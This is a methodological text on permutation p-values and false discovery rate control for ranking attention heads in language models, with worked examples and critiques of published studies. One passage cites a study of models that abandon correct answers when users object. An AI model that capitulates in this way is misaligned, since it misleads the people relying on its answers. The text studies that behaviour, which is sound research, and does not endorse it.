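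Another version replaces each score with its distance from the average null score. The average then has to include the head's own score, because otherwise the calculation treats the head differently from the draws and they are no longer exchangeable. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (Barber and Samworth, 2025) gives a statistic of this kind that also divides by the standard deviation of the head's score and its draws together.

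Draws that tie with the head should count as reaching its score. For example, a neuron that never activates on the chosen prompts has zero association with the labels and with every shuffled version of them. Counting ties gives this neuron a sensible p-value of 1, whereas counting only strictly higher draws would give it 1/(B+1), the smallest value possible.

Counting ties makes the test conservative, especially for coarse scores such as a probe's accuracy on 20 examples. Hemerik and Goeman describe a randomised p-value that avoids this:

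$$p' = \frac{a + u\,c}{B+1}.$$

Here a is the number of draws that score strictly higher than the head, c is the number of scores equal to the head's, including its own, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The disadvantage is that a borderline head can pass or fail depending on u.

### What each draw has to repeat

Each draw must repeat every step that used the labels. If the researcher chose a probe's settings by comparing accuracies, the comparison must be repeated for every shuffle. Steps that ignored the labels need to run only once, so the researcher can store the heads' outputs and shuffle labels thousands of times without running the model again. Ignatiadis and Roquain (2026) prove a general version of this rule in *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance*. The scoring method can be learned from the data if it uses only quantities that the shuffles leave unchanged.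 For example, the researcher can divide a head's outputs by their standard deviation over all examples.

The shuffles also have to preserve any structure in the data that the null hypothesis does not rule out. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Each question appeared in several conversations with different objections, and a model might abandon its answer in some and keep it in others. To test whether a head's output separated the two outcomes, they shuffled the outcomes only among conversations about the same question. They used 200 shuffles in their scan of every head.

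Suppose a head's output depends only on the topic of the question, and the model gives in more often on questions about sport. The head's output then predicts whether the model gives in. Shuffling across all questions would spread the outcomes evenly over topics, so the shuffled scores would be low and the head would get a small p-value even though it has nothing to do with giving in. Shuffling within questions preserves the number of times the model gave in on each question, so every draw keeps the association with topic and the p-value stays large. Aamir and Bin Adil also computed their contrast within questions, which further protects against this problem.

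Shuffling outcomes only within each question reduces the number of possible shuffles. If the model gives in at the end of one of a question's four conversations, the outcomes can be arranged in four ways, so five such questions allow 4^5 = 1,024 shuffles in total. A question whose conversations all end the same way has only one arrangement, so it contributes nothing.

Phipson and Smyth recommend permuting samples rather than genes, because permutation assumes that the permuted items are independent and genes usually are not. For the same reason, shuffling prompt labels is better than shuffling scores among heads. A fixed seed doesn't guarantee reproducible shuffles. Aamir and Bin Adil found that looping over a Python set visited the questions in a different order in each process, which moved their thresholds by up to 0.02 until they sorted the questions first.

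### Separate, shared and pooled nulls

A ranking of m heads needs m p-values, and there are three common ways to organise the draws.

With separate nulls, each head has its own B random draws, as each part of the input did in the test by Burns and colleagues. Each p-value is valid by itself, even if the heads have very different null distributions. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1), which is often too large to be significant after correcting for m tests.

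With a **shared null**, the researcher scores one set of n null components, separate from the heads under test, and compares every head with that set. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1). This method assumes that a head without an effect is exchangeable with the null components. That assumption fails if, for example, the null components come from layers where scores are typically lower.

Because all the heads are compared with the same null scores, their p-values are dependent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that this dependence is positive, in a form under which BH still controls the FDR, and the result also appears in a textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). However, the guarantee is an average over all the null sets the researcher might have drawn. It does not hold for the particular set in hand, as *Smoothed Conformal Testing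 with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) notes. With 99 independent null components, a head that beats them all gets p = 0.01. But in about 5% of such sets, a null head's true probability of beating them all is above 3%, and this affects every head in the ranking.

**A pooled null.** Each head has B draws, but the researcher puts all the draws into one pool and adds the real scores of all m heads. Writing s_i for the score of head i and s_jk for the k-th draw of head j, Barber and Samworth define

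$$p_i = \frac{1}{m(B+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbb{1}\{s_j \ge s_i\} + \sum_{k=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{s_{jk} \ge s_i\}\right).$$

A head's pooled p-value is the share of all scores in the pool, real and null, that are at least as high as the head's score. The smallest possible value is 1/(m(B+1)), or about 1/(mB). Pooling also keeps the heads in the order of their scores, which using a separate null for each head can change.

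Pooling the nulls can give a modest gain. Barber and Samworth tested, for each of 1,025 online articles with more than five headlines, whether headlines containing a digit got more clicks. With a separate null for each article, BH yielded no discoveries even at a level of 0.5. With a pooled null, it yielded 11 at 0.2 but none at 0.1.

Even with pooling, each head needs random draws. The head ranked i-th has at least i real scores in its count, including its own, so its p-value is at least i/(m(B+1)). BH requires a p-value of at most qi/m, which is possible only if 1/(B+1) ≤ q, as Ignatiadis and Roquain show. At q = 0.10, each head therefore needs at least nine draws. With no draws, the formula gives i/m, the same p-value as when a ranking serves as its own baseline.

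### Compound p-values

Pooled p-values are generally not valid for each head. They are compound p-values, which are valid only on average over the hypotheses:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \,:\, \text{null } i \text{ true}} P(p_i \le t) \le t \quad \text{for all } t.$$

If 100 heads have no effect, ordinary p-values give each one at most a 1% chance of getting p ≤ 0.01. Compound p-values only require that, on average, at most one of the 100 gets p ≤ 0.01. A single head could do so every time, as long as the other 99 never did. In practice, the heads that get p ≤ 0.01 more than 1% of the time are those whose null scores are higher or more spread out than the rest.

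BH is fairly robust to this if the heads are independent. Barber and Samworth prove that its FDR is then at most 1.93 times the nominal level, and they construct a case where it is 7/6 of that level. Dividing the level by 1.93 restores the usual guarantee. But heads scored on the same prompts are rarely independent, and positive dependence, which is harmless for ordinary p-values, can inflate the FDR here. For 144 heads at q = 0.10, one of their constructions has an FDR of at least 0.21, and the general upper bound is about 0.56. These are worst cases, and the FDR for real rankings may be much lower, but applying BH to pooled p-values at 0.10 does not guarantee an FDR of at most 0.10.

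Even when the FDR is controlled, the weakest discoveries can be unreliable. In *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values*, Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis (2026) simulated 2,000 independent tests, 20 of which had real effects. At a medium effect size, BH on compound p-values had the intended FDR of 0.10, but the last discovery on the list was false more than half of the time. They recommend the stricter support-line procedure, which counts the k smallest p-values as discoveries, where k is chosen to minimise the k-th smallest p-value minus qk/m. With this procedure, the last discovery was false about 10% of the time. It still found 79% of the real effects, compared with 3% using ordinary t-tests, but these compound p-values relied on knowing how the noise varied across tests.

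### One head, three p-values

In a made-up example, a probe on head 3 of layer 8 in GPT-2 small identifies the topic of a text with 74% accuracy. The null hypothesis is that training the model added nothing to this score. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on every head of 99 copies of the model, each with new random weights.

- With a separate null, the researcher compares the head with the 99 heads at the same place in the copies. None reaches 74%, so p = 1/100 = 0.010.
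- A shared null needs far fewer copies. Seven of them contain 1,008 heads, of which 4 reach 74%, so p = 5/1,009 = 0.0050.
- The pooled null uses all 14,256 heads in the 99 copies, of which 57 reach 74%, and the 144 heads of the trained model, of which 6 do. This gives p = 63/14,400 = 0.0044.

| Design | Smallest possible p-value | Head 3 of layer 8 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.01 | 0.010 | The head is exchangeable with its own draws |
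| Shared | 0.001 | 0.0050 | Every head without an effect is exchangeable with the same 1,008 null heads |
| Pooled | 0.00007 | 0.0044 | Each head is exchangeable with its own draws, and validity on average is enough |

Suppose that 50 of the 57 high null scores come from the first layer, where the words alone reveal much of the topic. A first-layer head with 74% accuracy would also get a pooled p-value of 0.0044. But 50 of the 1,188 first-layer heads in the copies, or 4.2%, reach that accuracy. The pooled p-value is therefore almost ten times too small for that head, and it is probably too large for head 3 of layer 8.

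Pooling within layers fixes much of this. Each layer then has its own pool of 12 × 100 = 1,200 scores. If one null score in layer 8 reaches 74%, and no other trained head in that layer does, head 3 gets p = 2/1,200 = 0.0017. If the first-layer head is also the only trained head in its layer to reach 74%, its p-value is 51/1,200, or about 0.04. For a claim about one named head, a separate null with more draws is still safer, because the p-value then doesn't depend on the other heads' scores.

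## Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a ranking

Once every head has a valid p-value, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) takes four steps:

1. Choose the level q before seeing the results.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with its threshold, qi/m.
4. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold, call it k, and accept the first k heads. If there is no such i, accept none.

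The Holm procedure controls the family-wise error rate instead. It compares the smallest p-value with q/m, the next with q/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Bonferroni uses q/m throughout, so Holm accepts every head that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes a few more. Both procedures control the family-wise error rate regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

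The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) is BH with every threshold divided by

$$c(m) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}.$$

Dividing by c(m) makes the limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) hold under any dependence between the tests.

### A worked example with twelve heads

Suppose that a researcher tests 12 heads with 999 random draws each and sets q = 0.05. For BY, c(12) is about 3.10.

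| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Holm threshold | BY threshold | BH-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0013 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 | 0.0040 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.0167 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0208 | 0.0063 | 0.0067 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.0250 | 0.0071 | 0.0081 | 0.24 |
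| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0292 | 0.0083 | 0.0094 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.0333 | 0.0100 | 0.0107 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.0417 | 0.0167 | 0.0134 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 0.0458 | 0.0250 | 0.0148 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0161 | 0.90 |

Without a correction, five heads pass at 0.05. BH accepts four, because rank 4 is the last rank with a p-value below its threshold. Holm accepts two and stops at the third head. BY accepts only the first.

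BH accepts the third head even though its p-value of 0.014 is above its own threshold of 0.0125. If none of the 12 heads had an effect, an average of 0.15 heads would pass a cut-off of 0.0125. Only two heads pass it, and 0.15 is 7.5% of two, which exceeds the 5% target. With a cut-off of 0.0167, the average rises to 0.2, but four heads pass, and 0.2 is 5% of four, which meets the target. BH therefore uses the looser cut-off, and the third head's p-value is below it.

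The result can depend on a single draw. The fourth head's p-value is 0.016 because 15 of its 999 draws reached its score. With one more such draw, the p-value would be 0.017, above the threshold, and BH would accept only the first two heads.

The last column of the table gives adjusted p-values. A head's BH-adjusted p-value is the smallest q at which BH would accept it:

$$\tilde{p}_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{m\,p_{(j)}}{j}.$$

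For the third head, 12 × 0.014/3 = 0.056, but the fourth head gives 12 × 0.016/4 = 0.048. BH accepts both heads at q = 0.048, so both get an adjusted p-value of 0.048. This is not the probability that either head is a fluke. The third head's adjusted p-values under Holm and BY are 0.14 and 0.15, so a paper should name the procedure beside the number. *p.adjust* in R and *multipletests* in Python's *statsmodels* compute all three.

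### Why BH controls the false discovery rate

The argument for independent tests bounds how much each head without an effect adds to the share of false discoveries. Such a head adds 1/R if BH accepts it, where R is the total number of discoveries, and 0 otherwise. It is enough to show that each of these heads adds at most q/m on average.

Take one head without an effect, with p-value p_i. Replace its p-value with zero, run BH again, and call the number of discoveries R_i. This number is at least one, and it depends only on the other heads' p-values. In the original data, BH accepts head i exactly when p_i ≤ qR_i/m, and then R equals R_i. The head's average contribution is therefore

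$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{p_i \le qR_i/m\}}{R_i}\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{qR_i/m}{R_i}\right] = \frac{q}{m}.$$

The inequality holds because p_i is a valid p-value. Adding up the contributions of the m_0 heads without an effect gives

$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{m_0}{m}\,q.$$

If nine of the twelve heads had no effect, the FDR would be at most 0.0375 instead of 0.05.

This argument uses independence at one step, where the inequality requires the random threshold qR_i/m to be independent of p_i.

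### What positive dependence means

BH also works under a form of positive dependence. Deng and Fu (2026), in *The Randomized BH*, give the same bound of q times m_0/m for p-values that are valid and have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). To define it, call a set of p-value vectors increasing if raising any of the p-values in a vector never takes the vector out of the set. "At least ten heads have p-values above 0.2" describes an increasing set. PRDS holds if, for every head i without an effect and every increasing set D,

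$$P(\mathbf{p} \in D \mid p_i \le t) \text{ does not decrease as } t \text{ increases.}$$

In words, a small p-value for a head without an effect never makes large p-values elsewhere more likely. BH still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. In a list of R discoveries, each false one adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries. If false discoveries tend to come with small p-values elsewhere, they mostly occur in long lists, where each one adds little.

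An example with two heads shows how other kinds of dependence do harm. At q = 0.10 the BH thresholds are 0.05 and 0.10. Suppose that neither head has an effect, and that their p-values are linked as follows:

- With probability 0.05, the first head's p-value is below 0.05 and the second's is above 0.10.
- With probability 0.05, it is the other way round.
- With probability 0.05, both are between 0.05 and 0.10.
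- Otherwise both are above 0.10.

Each p-value is valid by itself, but BH makes a discovery in all of the first three cases. The FDR is 0.15, or 1.5 times the intended level, which is the maximum for two tests because c(2) = 1.5. For 144 heads at q = 0.05, the corresponding limit is about 0.28.

Heads in one model also depend on one another for reasons other than shared prompts. Heads in the same layer receive the same input, and later heads receive the output of earlier heads. In training studies, as Ha and colleagues note, heads also share the order of the training batches and the learning-rate schedule. Most of these dependencies probably make scores rise and fall together. For one-sided tests on normally distributed scores, PRDS holds if the score of every head without an effect has a correlation of zero or more with the score of every other head.

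Some ways of scoring heads create negative dependence. If each head's score is its share of the total damage from ablation, the scores add up to one, so a high score for one head leaves less for the rest. Subtracting the average of the other heads has a similar effect. The result for normal scores also doesn't cover two-sided tests, because a common shift can make one head's p-value smaller and another's larger.

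### When all heads share the same null draws

*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) explains that a shared null makes the p-values positively dependent because each p-value is a rank within the same reference set, so a change in that set moves them all in the same direction.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that this dependence is PRDS. The result also covers Storey's variant of BH, which estimates how many tests have no effect and relaxes the thresholds accordingly. The paper studies outlier detection, where a researcher uses half of a clean dataset to build a scoring rule, scores the other half as a reference sample, and then tests whether new points come from the same distribution. For a ranking, the reference sample is the set of null components and the new points are the heads.

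The proof assumes that the reference points are independent draws from one distribution, that the new points are independent of them and of one another, and that the scoring rule came from separate data. It also assumes continuous scores, to avoid ties. Deng and Fu assume only that the scores of the heads without an effect and the null scores are exchangeable, given the scores of the heads with real effects.

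Attention heads can violate even this weaker condition. Suppose the null components are 99 heads, each from a different copy of the model with random weights. The heads under test all come from one trained model, so those without an effect may be correlated in a way that the 99 null heads are not. Swapping a tested head with a null head would then change the joint distribution. The p-values may still be positively dependent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are. The theorem also doesn't apply when each head has its own null distribution, as in the twelve-head example.

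Other methods are less robust to a shared reference sample. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether any head has an effect. With n null components, the p-values of any two heads without an effect have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), or about 0.01 for 99 components. The effect of this small correlation adds up over many heads. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* calculates that Fisher's test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time in large samples with three times as many tests as reference points. The same formula gives about 15% for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 99 null components.

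### When BY is the safer choice

Burns and colleagues used BH for their tests of input features and found it robust enough in simulations, but suggested BY for arbitrary dependence. BH is a reasonable default for heads too, as long as the tests are one-sided and the heads affect one another mainly through shared prompts and inputs. BY is safer if the scores must sum to a fixed total, if the tests are two-sided, or if a paper's main claim depends on heads near the BH cut-off.

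The Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) procedure is considerably stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg (BH). Its divisor c(m) is about 5.6 for 144 heads, 7.0 for 588 and 9.1 for the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. Running BY at 0.05 on 588 heads is the same as running BH at 0.007.

For short lists, Holm is better than BY. In the twelve-head example, Holm accepts two heads and BY accepts one, even though Holm is also valid under any dependence and controls the stricter error rate. With 144 heads, if BY accepts five or fewer, Holm always accepts them too. BY becomes useful for longer lists. If the researcher has scored every head on the same null draws, the max-statistic correction is often better than either because it accounts for the actual dependence.

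### What the guarantee does not cover

The proportion of false discoveries in an individual list can differ a lot from the FDR. Suppose 20 of 144 heads have effects so strong that they always pass, and the other 124 have independent, uniformly distributed p-values. At q = 0.10, the FDR is 0.086, but about a third of the lists contain more than 10% false discoveries, and about one in fifteen contains 20% or more. Positive dependence between the heads usually widens this spread.

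BH also doesn't test the order of the heads, because each p-value compares a head with a null distribution, not with another head. In the twelve-head example, the first head has a p-value of 0.001 and the second 0.003. This is a difference of two draws out of 999, which is no evidence that the first head matters more. To claim that it does, the researcher would have to test the difference between the two heads' scores, for instance by comparing them prompt by prompt.

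The limit doesn't apply to the top five heads of a longer list either. The top of a list is usually more reliable than the rest, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose that 30 of 144 heads have modest effects, with p-values all close to 0.02. At q = 0.10 BH accepts all of them. On average, 2.3 of the other 114 heads have p-values below 0.02 by chance, and these rank above all 30 heads with real effects. About 8% of the whole list is false, but so is nearly half of the top five. A researcher who intends to report only five heads should decide this beforehand and control the family-wise error rate for them.

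Filtering the list after BH causes the same problem. If BH at 0.05 returns 100 heads, about five may be false. If the researcher then keeps the 20 with the most readable attention patterns, and all five false heads are among them, a quarter of the final list is false. An effect-size filter often removes flukes, but it can also remove mostly real effects, and the researcher can't tell which happened from the FDR of the original list.

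A researcher can soundly combine a filter with BH in two ways. The first is to filter before testing, using information unrelated to the p-values of heads without an effect, such as a head's layer or its score in a separate run of the model. BH then applies to the heads that remain, with a smaller m. The second is to include the minimum effect in the null hypothesis. The researcher then tests whether a head's score rose by more than 0.1, rather than testing whether it rose at all and discarding small rises afterward.

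### A census of heads in a video model

Most of these issues arise in the study by Ha and colleagues, which looked for heads that became more concentrated on a few video frames during training. They trained models of three sizes, with three random seeds each, and scored the heads at checkpoints throughout training. The score was zero if a head spread its attention evenly over the 16 frames and approached one if it concentrated on a few.

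They fitted each head's scores over training with one straight line, and then with two line segments joined at a bend. The test statistic was how much the bend improved the fit. The null distribution came from 20,000 simulated trajectories, each a straight line plus noise that carried over from one checkpoint to the next. The main rule selected heads that passed BH at 0.05 and whose scores rose by more than 0.1 between the first and last checkpoints. The table shows the effect of each part of the rule in the four main runs.

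| Run | Heads | Rise above 0.1 alone | BH alone | BH and rise | BY and rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, run A | 448 | 28 | 232 | 16 | 12 |
| 760M, run B | 448 | 69 | 226 | 23 | 14 |
| 1.03B, run A | 588 | 153 | 369 | 75 | 33 |
| 1.03B, run B | 588 | 44 | 496 | 26 | 20 |

BH kept between half and 84% of the heads. In the last run, its cut-off was 0.05 × 496/588, or 0.042, which is close to the uncorrected 0.05. Only the second condition made the selection small. Ha and colleagues point this out and add that the final list has no stated error rate. Even if the BH list of 232 heads met its 5% limit, it could contain about 12 false discoveries, and the guarantee does not rule out that most of the final 16 heads are among them.

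The two conditions also test different things, since a bend can go up or down, and most heads in these models became less concentrated. In run A of the smaller model, 57% of the heads with a large rise passed BH, compared with 52% of all heads. In the other three runs, heads with a large rise passed less often than heads overall (33% against 50%, 49% against 63%, and 59% against 84%). Passing BH was therefore poor evidence that a head belonged to the group the study was looking for. A test of whether the rise exceeded 0.1 would have addressed the question directly.

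The p-values themselves may also be unreliable. The simulated trajectories treat the checkpoints as evenly spaced, but the gaps between them grew during training. A head whose score changes at a constant rate per training step therefore traces a curve when plotted against checkpoint number, and a bent line fits that curve better than a straight one. Simulations based on training steps supported this concern, so Ha and colleagues describe the BH level as nominal and base their conclusions on the size of the rise and on repetition across runs.

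The 138 p-values of exactly zero in run A of the larger model are a minor flaw. Adding one to the numerator and denominator changes each to 1/20,001, or about 0.00005, which is still below the strictest BH threshold of 0.05/588, or about 0.000085.

The re-analysis with BY addresses the dependence between heads. It reduced every selection, by more than half in one run, but left none empty. The two runs of each model size still shared more heads than expected by chance (4 versus 0.4 in the smaller model, 5 versus 1.1 in the larger one). This is evidence that dependence alone did not produce the result. But BY, like BH, requires valid p-values, so it cannot correct a null distribution that is too narrow.

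### Which tests belong in the family

A study may test every head in several layers, on several tasks, in several models and with several versions of the analysis. Applying BH to all of these tests as one family can give very different results from applying it to each group separately.

Suppose a researcher tests the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on two tasks. On task A, 60 heads have strong effects, and on task B none do. If the researcher applies BH at 0.05 to all 288 tests together, the many discoveries on task A raise the p-value cut-off to about 0.011. Task B then gets 1.6 discoveries on average, all false, and the chance of at least one is 79% if the tests are independent. The pooled list still meets the 5% target because only about 4% of its discoveries are false. But a paper's section on "the heads for task B" would describe noise. With a separate correction for task B, the chance of any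 discovery there would be at most 5%.

Separate corrections have the opposite weakness. If a researcher tests ten tasks separately and no head is involved in any of them, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 40%. This matters if the paper reports only the tasks with discoveries.

The family of tests should match the claim. If the claim is a list of heads for one task, the family is all the heads tested on that task. If the claim is that at least one of ten tasks has specialised heads, the family has to include the tests from all ten tasks. A claim about layers is better tested with one score per layer, which in GPT-2 small means 12 tests instead of 144. A claim that a head matters in every one of eight models needs no correction across models, because all eight tests have to succeed, but a claim that it matters in at least one of them does need a correction.

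A researcher who tries three scores and three cut-offs on the same heads gets nine answers to the same question, and usually reports the best one. The most direct way to correct for this selection is to repeat the whole search in every random draw and compare the best real result with the best result from each draw.

*Borrowed Geometry* did this with 10,000 shuffles for its four heads in the top 38 of 192 for copying text, which is how their p-value rose from 0.0013 to 0.0133. Allowing only for a choice among cut-offs of 30, 38 and 50 heads gave 0.0037, and allowing for a choice among three attention scores as well gave the full increase. It is easy to reproduce. With the loosest cut-off, a shuffle succeeds if all four heads land in the top 50, which has a probability of

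$$\binom{50}{4} \Big/ \binom{192}{4} \approx 0.0042.$$

Three scores give three chances, or about 0.013.

That figure leaves out the choice to exclude a fifth head. Ablation on four tasks had singled out five heads, but the study's definition excluded one because it ranked only 114th for copying. The study gives a probability of 0.006 for four out of five heads in the top 38, but does not combine this with the other choices. By the same arithmetic, the probability that at least four of five heads land in the top 50 is 0.017 for one score and about 0.05 for three. Counting all of these choices raises the probability of such a coincidence from one in 750 to about one in 20.

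Kendiukhov defined the family most broadly. His study of gene-activity models contains 153 statistical tests in 37 analyses. He applied BH at 0.05 to the 95 tests that he classed as confirmatory, and 63 were significant. He then repeated the correction with all 153 tests and with one main test from each of 27 analyses. Twelve of his 17 headline findings had the same result in all three versions. Reporting this comparison is good practice because it shows which findings depend on how the researcher defines the family.

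But such a broad pool makes the correction lenient, because it includes results that were hardly in doubt, such as a correlation between attention and co-expression with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. With 63 discoveries among 95 tests, the BH cut-off is 0.033. One of the weaker findings was that layer 15 predicted the effects of switching off genes better than a simple correlation did, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.0009. Its adjusted p-value is 0.003 in the table of pooled results, but 0.017 after a Bonferroni correction for the 18 layers from which he picked it. The smaller family is more relevant here because the claim is about the best of 18 layers.

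BH-adjusted p-values from one family always keep the order of the uncorrected ones, although ties can occur, so readers can check a published correction by comparing the two orders. In Kendiukhov's table, an uncorrected 0.002 becomes 0.011 while an uncorrected 0.005 becomes 0.007. These two adjusted values cannot come from the same run of BH, so the table must combine at least two corrections, even though its caption describes only one.

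## How many random draws are enough

A head that beats all B of its random draws gets a p-value of 1/(B + 1), however far ahead it is. This is the lowest possible p-value, so it sets a minimum length for any list that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) can return.

### The shortest list BH can return

BH accepts the first r heads only if the r-th smallest p-value is at most qr/m. Since no p-value can be below 1/(B + 1), a list of r heads requires

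$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{q\,r}{m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \ge \frac{m}{q\,(B+1)}.$$

If at least this many heads are tied at the floor, BH accepts them all. The table gives the smallest possible r at q = 0.05. The last column gives the number of draws per head needed for BH to accept a single head at the floor, m/q − 1.

| Heads tested | 5 draws | 20 draws | 99 draws | 999 draws | 9,999 draws | Draws needed for one head |
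|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 (GPT-2 small) | impossible | 138 | 29 | 3 | 1 | 2,879 |
| 784 (Qwen2.5-7B) | impossible | 747 | 157 | 16 | 2 | 15,679 |
| 1,600 (Qwen3-14B) | impossible | 1,524 | 320 | 32 | 4 | 31,999 |
| 5,120 (Llama-3.1-70B) | impossible | 4,877 | 1,024 | 103 | 11 | 102,399 |

With five draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The most lenient BH threshold is q, at the last rank, so five draws can never give a discovery at q = 0.05, even if every head has a large effect. BH needs at least 19 draws per head at q = 0.05 and at least 9 at q = 0.10. For Bonferroni and Holm, the last column always applies, because both compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/m.

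The minimum can make the outcome all or nothing. Suppose that 20 heads of GPT-2 small have strong effects and beat all 99 of their draws. About one of the other 124 heads also reaches the floor by chance. The total of 21 is below the 29 that BH requires, so it accepts none. With 30 strong heads, it would accept all 30 at the same p-values. With 28 strong heads, BH accepts them only if at least one head without an effect also reaches the floor, which happens about 69% of the time if the tests are independent.

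Readers can use the inequality to check a published result. If a paper tests 144 heads with 99 separate draws each and reports ten BH discoveries at 0.05, its p-values cannot have come from the standard formula, (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The numbers in the last column are minimums, and a researcher who uses exactly that many draws will miss some real effects. Suppose a random draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the score of an important head. With 2,879 draws, BH can accept this head by itself only if none of them reaches its score, which has a 75% chance of happening. With 9,999 draws, up to two may reach it, and the chance of acceptance rises to 92%. With 28,799 draws, up to nine may reach it, and the chance is 99.9%. Ten times the minimum is a comfortable number when draws take little compute.

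*Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites a guideline of about 10,000 draws per test for 1,000 tests at an FDR of 0.05. By the inequality, this is just enough for a list of two discoveries, and a list of only one would need 19,999 draws per test.

### When more draws cannot help

Some baselines have a limited number of distinct draws. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so a researcher who claims that one head matters more than the others in its layer has only 11 heads to compare it with. The p-value cannot fall below 1/12, or about 0.083.

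Repeated sampling can easily hide this limit. If a script picks at random from the other 11 heads in the layer 999 times and no pick reaches the tested head's score, it reports p = 0.001, even though it just drew the same 11 heads about 90 times each. If the pool includes the tested head, the script picks that head about 83 times, each pick counts as a tie, and the p-value correctly comes out at about 0.084.

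Layers with more heads allow slightly smaller p-values. With 32 heads per layer, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, which is low enough for one test at 0.05 but not for two tests with a Bonferroni correction, where the threshold is 0.025.

Sets of heads from several layers have far more possible controls. For five heads in five different layers of GPT-2 small, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 layer-matched sets, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000004. For two heads from the same layer, there are only 66 possible pairs, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.015. A claim about one head needs another baseline, such as shuffled labels or positions where nothing is decided, which changes the null hypothesis.

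### Twelve sets of visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag ran into the floor in their study of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text together. They ranked its heads by how much attention each paid to the part of an image that a question was about. Such a ranking depends on how it is made, so they varied three choices:

- The question either described an object ("Find the truck") or gave the position of a picture in a row.
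- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the answer.
- The images were either comic panels or photographs.

In each of 12 settings, the top 100 heads, about 9% of the model's total, were compared with 20 layer-matched random sets.

They ran two tests on every set, with 400 items each. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, then subtracted the fall for an image unrelated to the question. In the steering test, they showed the model a grid of four pictures and forced the heads to attend to one of them. The score was the probability of the correct answer when they steered towards the right picture, minus that probability when they steered towards a wrong one.

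With 20 random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Holm's correction over 12 settings requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so no setting could have passed. In the masking test, seven of the 12 sets beat all 20 of their random sets, and all seven would have failed the correction.

Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for the two settings that combined a described object with attention from the question's tokens. Both sets beat all 250, so each had a p-value of 1/251, or 0.004, and a Holm-adjusted p-value of 12/251, or 0.048. The number of draws was close to the minimum of 239. If a single random set had matched one of the two, the matched set would have had the second-smallest p-value, which Holm multiplies by 11, giving an adjusted p-value of 22/251, or 0.088.

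The two sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, far above the random sets, which averaged 0.002 and −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The adjusted p-value was a borderline 0.048 only because there were just 250 draws.

The researchers write that only these two sets survive correction and that the floor limits the other ten. Five of those ten also beat all of their random sets, with smaller effects of 0.017 to 0.043. They missed significance because there were too few random draws, which is no reason to think their effects are due to chance. At q = 0.10, BH would have accepted all seven sets on the original 20 draws, because the threshold at rank seven is 0.10 × 7/12, or 0.058.

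In the steering test, by contrast, no discovered set did better than its controls, with p-values from 0.14 to 1. The 12 discovered sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17, while single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. More draws would estimate these p-values more precisely but would probably not make them small, because most of the discovered sets are well inside the null distribution.

This may be because the steering was strong. In a pilot with weaker steering, the two sets that had done best in the masking test scored 0.87 and 0.79, while the highest of the five random controls for each scored 0.03 and 0.35. With five draws the p-value is 1/6, and Kadir and Sonntag say that the pilot does not establish an effect. The pilot result is a good reason to run more draws with weaker steering.

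More draws can also make a trivial effect significant. In a further masking experiment, which hid one picture of a grid at a time, the researchers used 100 random sets per setting. Ten of the 12 discovered sets beat all 100. Two of those ten had effects of only 0.004 and 0.001, where the largest possible effect was 0.716. They still beat every random set because the random sets' effects hardly varied.

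### Adding draws only for promising results

Kadir and Sonntag added random draws for two of the 12 settings after seeing the results for all of them. This is legitimate here, although it sounds like fishing for significance.

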